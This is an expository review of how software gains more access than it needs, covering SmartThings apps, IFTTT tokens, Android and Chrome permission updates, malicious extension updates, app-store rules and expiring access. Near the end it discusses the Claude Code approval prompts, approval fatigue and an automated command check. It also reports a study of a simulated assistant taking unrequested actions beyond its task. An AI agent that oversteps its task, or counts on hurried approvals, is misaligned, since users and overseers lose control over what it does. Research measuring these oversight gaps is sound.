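Better documentation wouldn't help a developer whose platform offers only broad permissions. On SmartThings, Samsung's platform for controlling household devices, apps requested capabilities, each covering a set of commands and readings. An app that locked the door automatically needed only the `lock` command, but the capability for locks also included `unlock`.

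Fernandes, Jung and Prakash (2016), in *Security Analysis of Emerging Smart Home Applications*, examined 499 SmartThings apps. The documentation listed only 66 of the 93 commands, so they first obtained a complete list of what each of the 64 capabilities covered. They then wrote a tool to compare the commands and readings each app used with those its declared capabilities covered. At least 276 apps (55%) declared capabilities that covered commands or readings they didn't use.

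Some of that excess may have come from developers requesting whole capabilities by mistake, rather than being built in, and the 55% doesn't separate the two. The tool also wrongly marked 24 apps as overprivileged, mostly because their code chose commands while running. If the 276 still include those apps, the share is closer to 50%.

SmartThings also granted capabilities that the developer had not requested:

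1. An app that monitored batteries requested the battery capability.
2. SmartThings listed all the devices in the home that supported it, including the door lock. It didn't tell the user which capabilities the app had requested.
3. The user selected the door lock.
4. The app gained every capability of that lock, including the ability to unlock it and to set entry codes.

Developers could not avoid this by writing a better declaration. Fernandes and colleagues estimated that 213 apps (43%) gained capabilities this way. The estimate is conservative because they assumed users would choose devices with the fewest capabilities. Some apps probably had both problems, so the two percentages can't be added.

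The excess access was dangerous in practice. The researchers used a stolen token to make an existing app, built only to lock and unlock doors, plant a new entry code in a lock. They also surveyed 22 SmartThings users about a battery monitor. Twenty said they would want it to monitor their door lock, but only three realised it could send the lock's codes to somebody else.

Some developers depended on the extra access. The code in 68 apps used commands or readings from capabilities that the developers had not requested. One app turned a music player on and off through a capability it had not declared. If the developer had declared it, users would have seen two identical screens for choosing the player. Removing the automatic access would have broken apps like this one.

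### Tokens for automatic rules

IFTTT ("If This Then That") runs users' rules across online accounts and devices, such as a rule that turns off the oven when the smoke alarm sounds. It connects to each outside service through a channel, which offers triggers and actions. The user authorises the channel once, and IFTTT stores an OAuth token for it.

An IFTTT token could allow more than a rule needed in two ways. It could cover triggers and actions that the rule didn't use, since channels offered an average of 3.5 triggers and 2 actions each, while a rule needed one trigger from one channel and one action from another. It could also allow operations that the channel didn't offer in any rule. For example, the Google Drive channel's four actions all added or created content, but its token could delete files.

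Fernandes, Rahmati and colleagues measured the second kind of excess in *Decoupled-IFTTT* (2017). They could not read IFTTT's tokens, so they obtained tokens with the same scopes, either by registering an imitation of IFTTT or by attacking their own test accounts. They then called each outside service's functions twice, once with the valid token and once with a damaged one. A difference in the error messages indicated whether the valid token had access to that function or the test had supplied bad input. Finally, they judged by hand which functions the channel's triggers and actions could require.

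The researchers tested 941 functions across 24 channels and found excess access in 18 channels (75%). Those 18 could reach an average of 26 functions they did not need. About 66% of the functions the tested channels could reach were not used by any trigger or action. The researchers chose popular channels and every channel for a physical device that they could test, so the sample was not random.

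These percentages come from a preprint. The peer-reviewed version, *Decentralized Action Integrity for Trigger-Action IoT Platforms* (Fernandes, Rahmati and colleagues, 2018), replaced them with three case studies that were not meant to be exhaustive. All three channels had excess access, which confirms that the problem existed but doesn't show how common it was.

The cases also differ in who could have fixed them. The home-security company MyFox offered no scopes, so IFTTT had to request full access to its API. Some of the excess access to Google Drive may have been avoidable, because Google already offered a per-file permission. That permission would probably have been enough to upload or create a file, though perhaps not to add a row to a spreadsheet the user already had. In the preprint, 107 of 128 channels requested scopes with names such as "ifttt" that did not reveal what they covered.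 Either IFTTT or the outside service could have written a given channel.

### What finer permissions gain and cost

If a platform splits a permission covering ten operations into ten permissions, a program that needs one operation can request only that one, but its developers may still request more. A direct test of whether splitting reduces over-requesting would compare the same apps' requests before and after a split. The cases of TravisCI, CircleCI and the Google Drive apps come fairly close to this. The two pipeline services used narrower permissions where a code host offered them, but most of the Drive apps did not.

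Finer permissions also mean longer lists. The 64 SmartThings capabilities covered 93 commands and 85 readings, so a separate permission for each would mean 178. Developers would have more to choose from, and users might have to approve many more entries. They would also have more opportunities to leave something out. If a developer forgets each needed permission with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of a complete declaration with m needed permissions is

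$$(1-q)^m$$

If a developer has a 2% chance of omitting each permission a program needs, a program that needs two permissions has a 4% chance of an incomplete declaration. If splitting permissions into narrower ones raises the number to ten, the chance rises to 18%. Testing will catch many omissions, but it may miss those that affect only rarely used features.

Splitting a permission can also raise measured overprivilege without increasing any app's access. Suppose Android had offered one permission for both network state and Wi-Fi state. An app that needed either would have passed Stowaway's check. With separate permissions, if the app needs only one but its developer requests both to be safe, it has the same access as before but now counts as overprivileged. Stevens and colleagues found that a permission's breadth had no significant effect on needless requests, but their study counts a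 permission as needed even if an app uses only one function out of a hundred, so it can't measure the excess access built into broad permissions.

Grouping permissions by risk would keep the list shorter. Fernandes, Jung and Prakash suggest, for example, separating permission to turn an oven on from permission to turn it off, because turning it on could start a fire, while turning it off might only leave dinner undercooked. But risk depends on the device, since switching off an alarm is more serious than switching off a lamp. The researchers also warn that users have difficulty with fine-grained systems, and they propose further user studies to find a workable level of detail.

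Another approach is to let developers request narrow permissions while users approve broader groups. But if approval covers the whole group, separating the permissions may not limit what an app can access. Taylor and colleagues noted in 2017 that Android's permission to write to a calendar also let an app read it, because both permissions were in the same group.

For IFTTT-style services, the 2018 paper proposes giving each rule its own narrow tokens without asking the user to approve each one:

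1. The user connects an account through an app on their phone, and the account's provider gives that app a broad transfer token.
2. The user chooses a trigger or action for a rule.
3. The phone app exchanges the transfer token for a token limited to that function, and possibly to particular values, such as setting a thermostat to 68°F.
4. The phone app sends only the narrow token to the cloud service that runs the rule.

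The user still approves each account only once. In tests, the design added less than 15 milliseconds to each rule and reduced the number of rules the system could process by 2.5%. The broad access remains on the user's phone, so an attacker who took over the phone app could still misuse it. Once every connected provider supported the new tokens, breaking into the cloud service would no longer expose broad tokens for all its users.

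## How does access grow after it is first approved?

A program's access can grow after a user has approved it, because developers keep releasing new versions. A new version may request more permissions or use existing ones for a new purpose. Android and Chrome normally install updates automatically, so users may not notice either change.

### Two long-run studies of Android apps

*Permission Evolution in the Android Ecosystem* (Wei, Gomez and colleagues, 2012) covers 1,703 versions of 237 popular free apps, each of which had at least one version a year from 2009 to 2012. Developers added permissions 857 times and removed them 183 times, and only about 16% of the apps kept the same list throughout. Changes to Android's own set of permissions explained only 19 of these 1,040 additions and removals.

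The researchers also ran Stowaway on every version.

| Change over the period | Share of apps |
|---|---|
| Became overprivileged | 19.6% |
| Stopped being overprivileged | 11.6% |
| Stayed overprivileged | 25.2% |
| Stayed within their needs | 43.6% |

The overprivileged share therefore rose from 36.8% to 44.8%, a net increase of about 19 apps. Some of that rise is probably due to misclassification. Stowaway's permission map covered Android 2.2, but one of the most common additions among apps that became overprivileged was a permission introduced in Android 2.3 for near-field communication, the short-range radio used in contactless payment. Unless somebody had updated the map, Stowaway would have counted this permission as unnecessary even in apps that used it legitimately.

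Android's permissions did not become noticeably finer between April 2009 and December 2011. Their number rose from 103 to 165, but 49 of the 62 extra permissions were unavailable to outside developers. Wei and colleagues found only one case in which narrower permissions might have replaced a broad one, and no sign that Google had designed the new ones as replacements. A developer whose narrowest suitable permission was too broad in 2009 would usually have had the same problem at the end of 2011.

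Taylor and Martinovic, in *To Update or Not to Update*, covered far more apps over a shorter period. They took eight snapshots of Google's app store between October 2014 and September 2016 and compared the 380,843 apps that appeared in all of them. They counted only the 24 permissions that Android classes as dangerous because those permissions protect sensitive data. In an average quarter, 1.87% of apps increased their number of permissions and 1.42% reduced it. These rates are low partly because many apps received no updates. The average number of permissions grew fastest among apps with more than a million downloads, from 3.40 to 3.58, and free apps were more likely than paid ones to add permissions.

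The quarterly figures show growth slowing.

| Quarter ending | Apps with more permissions | Apps with fewer |
|---|---|---|
| June 2015 | 2.15% | 1.04% |
| September 2015 | 2.67% | 1.26% |
| December 2015 | 1.86% | 1.45% |
| March 2016 | 1.34% | 1.51% |
| June 2016 | 2.03% | 1.47% |
| September 2016 | 1.15% | 1.77% |

Apps requested more permissions over the two years Taylor and Martinovic studied, but in two of the last three quarters, more apps cut permissions than added them. Their conclusion that apps are becoming hungrier for permissions therefore looks doubtful by the end of the period. They also counted requests without checking whether apps used the permissions, so their study can't show how much of the growth was excessive.

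### Why update rules encourage early requests

When an update to an early Android app requested new permissions, users who didn't approve them stayed on the old version, which the developer had to keep supporting. Calciati, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2020) say in *Automatically Granted Permissions in Android apps* that most developers therefore requested extra permissions in their first releases, so that later versions could use them without another prompt.

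They give no count to support "most", and the frequency with which the 237 popular apps in the earlier data added permissions suggests that developers did not anticipate everything. A direct test, which neither study reports, would look for permissions that one version declares but does not use and a later version uses.

Chrome has a similar rule. According to Google's *Permission warning guidelines*, if an update adds a permission that triggers a warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts the permission. Maddock, in *I lost 50,000 Chrome extension users after adding required permissions*, describes such an update to his extension for watching videos with other people. He wanted to allow pop-up windows on one website, but the only suitable permission also covered settings for the camera, microphone and location. The extension lost 50,000 users within a few days, compared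 with about 700 uninstalls on a normal day. Maddock thinks most of those users had already stopped using the extension and only remembered it when Chrome showed the prompt.

A simple model shows why a developer might ask early. Let p be the chance that the developer will want the permission later, L the number of users that a later prompt would lose, and c the number of people who would decide not to install the extension if it requested the permission from the start. Asking early loses fewer users on average if

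$$c < pL$$

If L is 50,000, as in Maddock's case, and the developer has only a 10% chance of wanting the permission later, asking early is better for the developer unless it deters at least 5,000 people. The users who install the extension then face the extra exposure, even though the developer will probably never need the permission.

Optional permissions weaken this incentive because people who refuse the request can keep using the extension. Maddock switched to an optional permission after the losses. He expected it to make his extension slightly more awkward to use, which is a much smaller problem than Chrome disabling it.

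Chrome's rule depends on whether a new permission adds a warning, not on how much risk it adds. According to an older version of Google's guidelines, the "tabs" permission shows no warning if the extension also requests access to all sites. A developer who obtains the broadest access first can therefore add some permissions later without a prompt. Other permissions still trigger one. Chrome disabled 1Password's password-manager extension when an update requested permission to communicate with other programs on the computer, even though the extension could already read and change data on every website.

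### What runtime requests changed on Android

Runtime requests, available since Android 6 in October 2015, let a developer add a feature in an update and ask for access when someone first uses it. The update installs whether or not the user later grants access. This removes the main reason for requesting dangerous permissions before a feature needs them.

Android 6 also sorted dangerous permissions into groups. Once a user had approved one permission in a group, a later version of the app could add others from that group without a prompt. For example, an app might have permission to read the phone's state so it could pause during calls. Its next version could add permission to make calls or read the call history, because all three were in the same group. Android 9 moved the call history to a separate group, but Calciati and colleagues found that the underlying problem remained.

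Researchers compared the manifests of 2,865,553 app releases to find updates that requested new dangerous permissions from a group the previous release had already drawn on. Android would grant these permissions without asking the user. About 17% of apps from ApkPure, an independent app store, had made at least one such request, as had about 7% of those from AndroZoo, a research archive.

These percentages overstate the growth in access. They seem to include apps that already had permission to write to the phone's storage and later requested permission to read it, which the write permission already allowed. The paper's breakdown by permission leaves out such redundant requests. It adds up to about 1,550 cases on ApkPure and 23,600 on AndroZoo, fewer than the 2,135 and 55,442 apps behind the percentages. So at most about 12% of the ApkPure apps and 3% of the AndroZoo apps could have gained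 new access this way, assuming their users had approved the earlier permission.

Static analysis found code that could use at least 56% of the silently granted permissions. Some of that use was unrelated to the app's purpose. One version of a children's quiz game requested access to the list of accounts on the phone. A version released two days later also requested access to the contacts, which were in the same permission group, and sent the whole contact list to an outside server. Comparing the two versions' manifests would have revealed the new request, which Android did not show to the user.

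### When the manifest stays the same

If D₁ and D₂ are the permissions declared by two versions of a program, a check for manifest changes reports

$$D_2 \setminus D_1$$

A new version of a program may do something very different with its old permissions even if it requests no new ones. A record of the permissions it uses may not change either. For example, an extension that already reads every page for a legitimate purpose uses the same permission when it starts copying those pages to a stranger.

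Browser extensions are especially exposed to this because many have broad host permissions and because a new owner or an intruder can send an update to all their users. Three cases show how much a manifest comparison would have caught.

**The Great Suspender.** This free Chrome extension saved memory by suspending inactive tabs, and it had about two million users. McConnell (2021), in *Malware in open-source web extensions*, who took part in the investigation, describes what happened after its creator decided to give it up:

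1. In June 2020, the creator transferred the extension to a buyer whose identity he did not disclose.
2. In October, the new owner released a version that loaded and ran a script from an outside server. The owner also added permissions to intercept web requests, after making minor changes to justify them.
3. About a month later, the owner released a version without the script. Most users kept the malicious version, which seems to have turned off automatic updates.
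4. On February 4, 2021, Google forcibly removed the extension from users' browsers.

McConnell feared that the script was collecting logins, but the investigators could not confirm this. The server sent harmless code to anyone who requested the script directly.

Comparing manifests would have revealed the October release's new request to intercept web traffic, which is a good reason to question a tool for suspending tabs. CNCF's *The Great Suspender*, an entry in the open-source foundation's catalogue of software compromises, reports that the manifest change was missing from the public source code, so the comparison would have had to use the package in Chrome's store. The November release would have looked harmless in such a comparison because it kept October's permissions and added none.

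It isn't clear whether Chrome prompted users to approve the October permissions. Lifehacker's *Ditch ‘The Great Suspender’ Before It Becomes a Security Risk* reports that the extension started asking for new permissions, while CNCF says that most active users received the update automatically. If the extension already had access to all sites, the new permissions may not have triggered a warning.

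In December 2024, attackers took over a Chrome extension without buying it. The extension belonged to Cyberhaven, which sells software that stops employees from leaking company data. According to Cyberhaven (2024), a phishing e-mail led one of its employees to Google's real consent page for connected apps. The employee approved an app called "Privacy Policy Extension", which gave the attackers permission to publish in Chrome's store. They did not need the employee's password, and Google did not ask for a second login factor.

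The attackers copied a clean version of the extension, changed one file and added another. Their version passed the store's security review, and Chrome delivered it to some of Cyberhaven's customers. It collected access tokens and account details from people logged in to Facebook, apparently to reach their advertising accounts.

Cyberhaven mentions no new permissions. Its *Final analysis* (2025) summarises an independent investigation, which found that the malicious code could potentially reach user data through the extension's permissions. Comparing permissions would therefore probably have revealed nothing. Comparing the whole manifest might have revealed a new entry in its list of scripts if the attackers had registered their added file there, but Cyberhaven does not say whether they did.

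The attackers gained access through the request on Google's consent page, which concerned Cyberhaven's publishing account and not the extension. Cyberhaven has since required its security team to review every such request and set up alerts to tell staff when a new version of the extension appears in the store. The investigators identified more than 30 other extensions, with over 2.6 million users in total, that the same campaign may have compromised.

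**ModHeader** lets web developers edit headers, the technical information sent with each web request, and had about 1.6 million installs on Chrome and Edge. The Hacker News' *Google and Microsoft Pull ModHeader With 1.6 Million Installs* (2026) reports that the security firm Stripe OLT found a hidden system for collecting browsing history in the official Chrome version. Two other independent analyses described the same system, but none of the analyses has shown that the extension's owner stole anything.

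The browser extension ModHeader contained a collector that could record the domain of each page a user visited and send those domains to an outside server once a day. The collector ran only in browsers that matched an internal list, which was empty. A routine update could have filled that list and started the collection without requesting any new permission, so comparing manifests would not have revealed the change. Monitoring the extension's network traffic before such an update would not have revealed the collector either, because it had nothing to send. Automated checkers had rated ModHeader low risk. Microsoft and Google removed it from their stores in July 2026.

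Who controlled ModHeader at the time is unconfirmed, so it isn't known whether a sale led to the collector. Sales have led to harmful updates elsewhere. *19 Chrome and Edge Extensions Deliver a Wallet Drainer and Credential-Stealing Payloads* (Zanki, 2026) describes a campaign to steal cryptocurrency and passwords. According to TecnoAndroid's *Estensioni Chrome e Edge infette*, the attackers bought five of the extensions from their creators, then infected them through automatic updates. One had at least 70,000 users on Chrome at the time. Comparing manifests would have caught these updates only if they had needed permissions the extensions didn't already have.

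Some extensions can change their behaviour without an update. Zargarov's *When Productivity Extensions Become Attack Platforms* describes 32 malicious extensions, with more than 6,150 users in total, that posed as simple tools such as note-taking apps. Most of them fetched instructions from a server run by their operators, who could change which websites triggered additional actions without publishing a new version. A reviewer comparing successive releases would not find such a change, even by reading all the code, because the manifest and the code in the store would stay the same.

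## Do justification rules and approval prompts reduce excessive requests?

An app store can refuse to publish an app or an update, so it can require developers to justify a permission before any user sees the request. In 2017, Google started warning developers whose apps requested permissions that similar apps did without. In 2018, it announced that developers would have to justify access to text messages and call records. Both measures apply to the permissions developers declare. An approval prompt instead lets users decide what to grant, and it gives developers a reason to request less only if they lose something when users refuse.

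### What Google Play demands

Under Google's rules as of April 2024, access to text messages or call records involves these steps:

1. The developer checks whether the app qualifies. Normally it must be the phone's default app for text messages, calls or assistance.
2. An app that isn't a default may qualify for a temporary exception, for example for backups, spam blocking or automation. The permission must serve the app's core function, and no other method may be available.
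3. The developer declares the use in a form and describes the core function prominently in the store listing.
4. Google reviews the declaration, and may remove an app that fails the review or has no form.
5. If the use changes, the developer must submit the form again. Deceptive or undeclared use can cost the developer the app's place in the store or the whole account.

Google's *Permissions used only in default handlers* also requires default apps to have a privacy policy and to be able to do the job, so a default messaging app must be able to send texts.

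Google defines an app's core function as its main purpose, without which the app would be "broken or rendered unusable". For these permissions, this definition settles the kind of question the plumber's bookkeeping app raised. A developer can't justify reading call records by saying that advertising pays for the app. But the definition also excludes minor features that some users value.

*Reminder SMS/Call Log Policy Changes* (Bankhead, 2019) lists what Google's reviewers consider: whether an average user would understand why the app needs full access, how much the feature benefits users, how important the permission is to the app's core function, whether a narrower alternative exists, and what risk would arise if every app with the same use had the access. Under the last criterion, Google can refuse an honest developer because of what other developers might do with the same access.

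The form is a weak defence against programs that change after approval. A developer who wants to hide a new use can choose not to report it, and Google then has to discover the change some other way.

### A 98% fall, and some lost features

Google announced the restriction in October 2018 and gave developers 90 days to remove the permissions or submit a form. By mid-January 2019, according to Bankhead, tens of thousands of developers had done one or the other. Google extended the deadline to March 9 for those who had submitted a form and prepared to remove apps whose developers had done neither.

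In *How we fought bad apps and malicious developers in 2019*, Ahn (2020), a product manager at Google, reports that the number of apps accessing this data fell by 98%. He gives no counts and doesn't separate apps whose developers dropped the permissions from apps that Google removed. He says the remaining 2% need the data for their core function, but a rule that excludes all other apps makes this almost automatic.

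The 98% therefore measures lost access, only some of which was excessive. Many apps could do the same job with less access. An app that read text messages to verify a phone number could switch to Google's SMS Retriever, which requires no permission. An app that sent invitations could open the user's own messaging app with the text filled in. Most of the Google Drive apps in the 2015 sample did not use a narrower permission when it was optional, but for text messages, Google made developers use the narrower method or give up the feature.

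Other apps had no substitute for the access. Cerberus, an anti-theft app, let owners text commands to a lost phone that had no internet connection. Google refused its request, and Android Police's *Google's new SMS and call permission policy is crippling apps* (2019) reports that the developer removed the permissions and the features that depended on them. ACR Call Recorder used the call log to match phone numbers to recordings, which the policy made impossible, according to XDA Developers' *Google will remove unapproved apps that use call log/SMS permissions*. Google's 2024 rules still don't allow this access for device locators, remote control of phones or call recorders. These apps needed the access to do what their users wanted, but Google decided that the features didn't justify the risk.

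Tasker, a popular automation app, fared better. Google refused it at first but then added task automation to the exceptions, as Android Central's *Tasker to lose SMS and call functionality in January 2019* (2018) reported that November. Wakdev, a developer whose own automation apps stood to lose functions such as sending a text, says users of automation apps had protested to Google. A little-known app with an unusual purpose might not attract that support.

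Google suspended Titanium Backup in February 2019 after what seems to have been a procedural problem. SlashGear's *Popular Titanium Backup Android App Gets Booted From Google Play Store* (2019) reproduces a message in which the developer said it had already removed the permissions and had tried several times to complete the form, which kept appearing. These reports mostly concern well-known apps, so they don't show how many legitimate features disappeared.

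### Telling developers what similar apps do without

Google's earlier measure left the decision to developers. Peddinti, Bilogrevic and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Permission Requests in Mobile Apps*, describe a warning that Google introduced in August 2017:

1. Software represents each app as a list of 200 numbers, based on its name, description and category and on which apps users click on together in the store. Apps with similar functions get similar lists.
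2. When a developer submits a version for automated testing, the software picks out the 150 to 200 most similar apps.
3. If fewer than 1% of them request one of the app's permissions, the developer sees a warning. Google raised this threshold to 3% in September 2018.
4. The developer can remove the permission or ignore the warning, which reappears with the next version if the permission is still unusual.

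The warning also said that unnecessary permissions could affect the app's visibility in the store. Developers may have responded to this possible penalty as well as to the comparison with their competitors.

By February 2019, 59% of the warned apps had removed at least one permission. The Google researchers compared the warned apps with two other groups.

| Group | Apps | Removed at least one permission | Average number removed |
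|---|---|---|---|
| Warned | 19,215 | 59% | 2.7 |
| Had unusual permissions, but no warning | About 12,000 | 45% | 1.7 |
| Had no unusual permissions | More than a million | 9% | 0.3 |

The middle row is the fairest comparison. If the warned apps would otherwise have behaved like that group, the warning accounts for 14 percentage points, or about 2,600 apps, and most of the 59% would have removed something anyway. Even 14 points may be too high, because Google didn't assign the warnings at random. The unwarned developers were those who didn't receive its pre-launch test reports. They may have updated their apps less often, and an app can drop a permission only in a new version.

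Developers also kept most of the permissions that the warnings named, removing 5,725 of 28,446 (20%). So at most 30% of the warned apps dropped a named permission, and at least about half of the apps that removed something removed only other permissions. Peddinti and colleagues suggest that the warning prompted developers to review their whole list. That would fit the larger average number of removals, but developers might also have removed those other permissions while reworking an app for unrelated reasons. The text-message rule took effect during the study's last months and may also account for some removals.

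Responses varied widely by permission. Developers removed the permission to list the phone's accounts from 65% of the apps flagged for it, but removed the camera permission from only 7% of the apps flagged for that. The study didn't check whether apps used the permissions they kept, so it can't show how many of the ignored warnings were mistaken.

Like the comparison of Microsoft 365 apps, the method misses unnecessary permissions that many developers request. Peddinti and colleagues describe these misses as cases where more than 97% of similar apps request the same unnecessary permission. But under their own threshold, the method misses many more cases, because an unnecessary permission triggers no warning if 3% of similar apps request it, such as six out of 200.

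### Who reads an installation warning?

Early Android relied on users to turn down apps that asked for too much. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) reported how often users looked at the permissions list shown before installation. In an online survey of 308 users, 17.5% said they had looked at it the last time they installed an app. In a laboratory study, the researchers watched 24 people whom they had asked to install a coupon app. Four looked at the permissions, 10 knew about the list but didn't look, and 10 were unaware of it. The laboratory sample is small, but its 17% is close to the survey result.

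Few users fully understood the warnings. Only 8 of 302 survey respondents (2.6%) answered all three of their multiple-choice questions correctly. An answer had to include every correct option and no wrong ones, though 53% of answers contained at least one correct option. Android's wording caused some of the confusion. Android listed permission to place phone calls under the heading "Services that cost you money", and 32% of respondents thought this permission let an app charge purchases to their credit card, while 35% chose the correct answer.

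Such inattention weakens the pressure on developers, because an extra permission will usually deter few users if only one in six looks at the list. It will still deter some. Five of the 25 laboratory participants could describe cancelling an installation over permissions. Six of the 25 had learned about permissions from user reviews or articles, so a few attentive users can influence others.

*Delaying Informed Consent* (Mayya and Viswanathan, 2019) explains that apps had three years to move to Android 6's runtime prompts, and that staying on an older version gave them better access to users' information.

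### What a 93% approval rate can mean

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval by default before running commands or changing files. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. Anthropic linked the figure to approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to them.

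The figure alone can't show this, because careful users will also approve nearly everything if nearly every request is reasonable. Let b be the share of requests that deserve refusal, h the share of those that the user refuses, and f the share of reasonable requests that the user refuses by mistake. The approval rate is

$$A = (1-b)(1-f) + b(1-h)$$

Very different users can have the same rate.

| User | b | h | f | A |
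|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses exactly the right requests | 7% | 100% | 0% | 93% |
| Refuses 7% of requests at random | 7% | 7% | 7% | 93% |
| Refuses most bad requests and a few good ones | 2% | 60% | 6% | 93% |

The last row uses rates from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), an experiment in which people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. The 34 participants who had to approve every action allowed 94% of the required ones and 40% of the unrequested ones, or 73% overall. At those rates, they would have approved 93% of actions if only 2% had gone beyond the task. Participants who wrote rules in advance blocked fewer of the unrequested actions. All participants read plain descriptions of familiar actions, so the first group's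 60% refusal rate for unrequested actions may not apply to programmers reading commands.

Measuring h for a coding agent depends on having requests known to be dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and each saw one dangerous command in place of a normal permission prompt. Of these, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with fatigue.

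This is much better evidence of careless approval than the 93%, but the exact rate may not hold elsewhere. The testers worked in a test environment, where a mistake couldn't damage their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

By then, the approval rate for permission prompts had reached 97%, yet users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. They evidently don't approve everything out of habit. But a programmer may reject a plan because it would produce the wrong design, so the rejection rate doesn't show that people examine the access a plan requires.

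Prompts can also lead users to grant more access. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands to run without approval. Many of these rules were very broad. For example, a rule that allows any Python program lets the agent do almost anything Python can do. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off altogether. A user who would have approved 50 narrow requests may therefore grant far more access than those requests covered.

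Even an attentive user may lack the information to judge a request. Parkinson and colleagues point out that approval systems rarely account for what access an agent already has or how often it has asked. For example, permission to send a message looks harmless to a user who doesn't know that the agent can also read confidential files.

### A penalty, a comparison or a prompt

The text-message rule had by far the largest reported effect. Google's figure has no comparison group, but ordinary turnover probably explains little of it, since only 9% of the apps without unusual permissions removed any permissions during the study of warnings. Google had advantages that it wouldn't have with every permission. Few kinds of app need to read text messages, and Google could offer substitutes for some of the common uses. Many more kinds of app have a plausible reason to request location, so a list of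 permitted uses would be longer and reviewers would face more doubtful cases.

The peer warning had a much smaller effect, but its mistakes did less harm. A developer with a good reason for an unusual permission can ignore the warning, whereas Cerberus's users lost a way to find their phones. A store could combine the two by using peer comparison to choose which requests its reviewers examine, as the Microsoft 365 researchers recommended.

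Prompts have the weakest record of getting developers to request less access. Unlike a store's rule, though, they can account for differences between users, such as whether a phone owner wants an anti-theft app to read text messages. They only do this if they are rare and clear enough for people to read them.

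## Does access that expires solve the problem?

Store rules and approval prompts affect whether a program gets access in the first place. They don't end access that nobody needs any more, but three other mechanisms can:

- **Revocation after disuse** takes access away once nobody has used it for some time.
- **A grant with a fixed end** stops at a set time, even if the holder is still using it. If the holder can renew it, it is called a lease.
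- **Elevation on request**, or just-in-time access, withholds a powerful permission until somebody asks for it, then grants it for a limited period.

All three can shorten the time that somebody holds a permission, but none of them makes the permission itself any narrower.

### Android's reset for unused apps

Since Android 11, phones have taken permissions away from apps that their owners have stopped using. Android Developers' *App hibernation* and the Android Open Source Project describe the process:

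1. Android keeps track of when each app was last in use.
2. After a few months without use, it resets every permission that the app obtained through a prompt, as if the user had chosen "Deny".
3. It notifies the user.
4. If the user opens the app again, the app has to ask for those permissions again.

Google has not said publicly how long "a few months" is. A spokesperson confirmed to The Register (2021) that Google was being vague on purpose, so that nobody could game the limit. However, a standard developer tool displays the setting, which was 90 days on the phone in billauer.co.il's *Android 12*.

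Android applies this limit to the whole app, not to each permission. If somebody opens a weather app every morning and once gave it microphone access for a voice search they never use, the app will keep that access for as long as they keep checking the weather. The plumber's bookkeeping app would keep the contacts permission for the same reason. Android can also count an app as used when another app uses one of its components, even if the user hasn't opened it for a year.

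The reset doesn't cover every app by default. In December 2021, Google began extending it to phones with Android 6 to 10, but it is on by default only for apps built for Android 11 or later (Visontay and Jiang, 2021, *Making permissions auto-reset available to billions more devices*). Users have to turn it on themselves for apps built for earlier versions. Apps without a launcher icon are exempt, although users are probably most likely to forget about those. Developers can also ask users for an exemption, which makes sense for an app that reports a child's location to a parent without anyone needing to open it.

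Google product manager N-Marandi (2021) reports in *What’s new in Android Privacy* that Android reset permissions for 8.5 million apps in 14 days, presumably counting each installed copy. Forgotten apps that still held permissions were evidently common. The figure doesn't show how many users later granted the permissions again, or how many lost a feature they wanted. *Stuck in the Permissions With You* (2023) still suggested that researchers examine whether the reset is usable and effective.

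### Tokens that stop working

Parkinson and colleagues point out that GitHub can issue an app a token that lasts one hour and covers only named repositories and permissions. Nobody has to remember to cancel the token, and a thief who finds it in a week-old log can't use it. But the app can get another token when it needs one. GitHub's workflow tokens have the same limitation, since each new job gets a new one.

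Many OAuth services also give an app a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that it can exchange for new access tokens without asking the user again. The security consultancy Compass Security reports in *Common Entra ID Security Assessment Findings* (2026) that a refresh token for Microsoft's services may last up to 90 days unless the customer limits it, and that repeated renewal can extend it further. A one-hour access token therefore limits what a thief can do with that token, but the app can keep its access beyond the hour unless the approval behind the token also ends.

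A temporary grant can be used to create a permanent one. With AWS's *IAM temporary delegation*, a customer approves short-term access so that an outside provider can set up its product. That access expires automatically, but if the product needs lasting access, the provider can use the temporary grant to create a role with capped permissions that remains afterwards. An auditor who checked only that the temporary grant had ended would miss the role.

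### Asking for access when it is needed

Elevation on request is mainly for administrators, whose roles are too powerful to hold all the time. Google Cloud's *Privileged Access Manager overview* describes a typical system:

1. An administrator creates an entitlement, which lists who may ask, which roles they can receive, the longest a grant can last and whether anyone must approve it.
2. A person or program on the list requests a grant and, if the entitlement demands it, gives a reason.
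3. Any approvers accept or refuse the request. If they don't respond to a request for immediate access within 24 hours, it lapses.
4. Google Cloud adds the roles to the requester's account and removes them when the grant ends.

Microsoft's identity service, Entra, has a similar feature. The AWS Security Blog's *Temporary elevated access management with IAM Identity Center* describes TEAM, a sample application that AWS offers and customers run themselves.

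| System | Who asks | Who approves | How long it lasts | What happens at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android | The app, through a prompt | The user | Until a few months of disuse | Android resets the app's permissions |
| GitHub app token | The app | Nobody, for each token | One hour | The token stops working, but the app can get another |
| Microsoft Entra, for Azure roles | Anyone eligible for the role | Optional approvers | Up to a maximum that the customer sets, from 1 to 24 hours | The role becomes inactive, but the person can still be eligible |
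| Google Cloud | People and programs listed in the entitlement | Optional approvers, at one or two levels | Up to the entitlement's maximum | Google Cloud removes the roles |
| AWS TEAM | Members of eligible groups | Optional approvers, never the requester | The period in the request | TEAM removes the assignment |

All three cloud systems let a customer turn approval off, so that an eligible person can activate the role without anyone else's consent. The reasons people give may not get much scrutiny either. Microsoft and AWS can both record a support ticket number with the request, but neither checks that the ticket exists. Google suggests letting a program look up the ticket and approve the request, which would at least catch an invented number.

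Access can last longer than its stated expiry. In TEAM, a session that starts just before the grant expires can continue afterwards. If sessions last an hour, a four-hour grant can give somebody nearly five hours of access. On Google Cloud, removing a role takes time to have effect throughout the system. These periods are easy to get wrong. In June 2025, AWS corrected the access windows given in the AWS Security Blog post *Implementing just-in-time privileged access to AWS with Microsoft Entra*.

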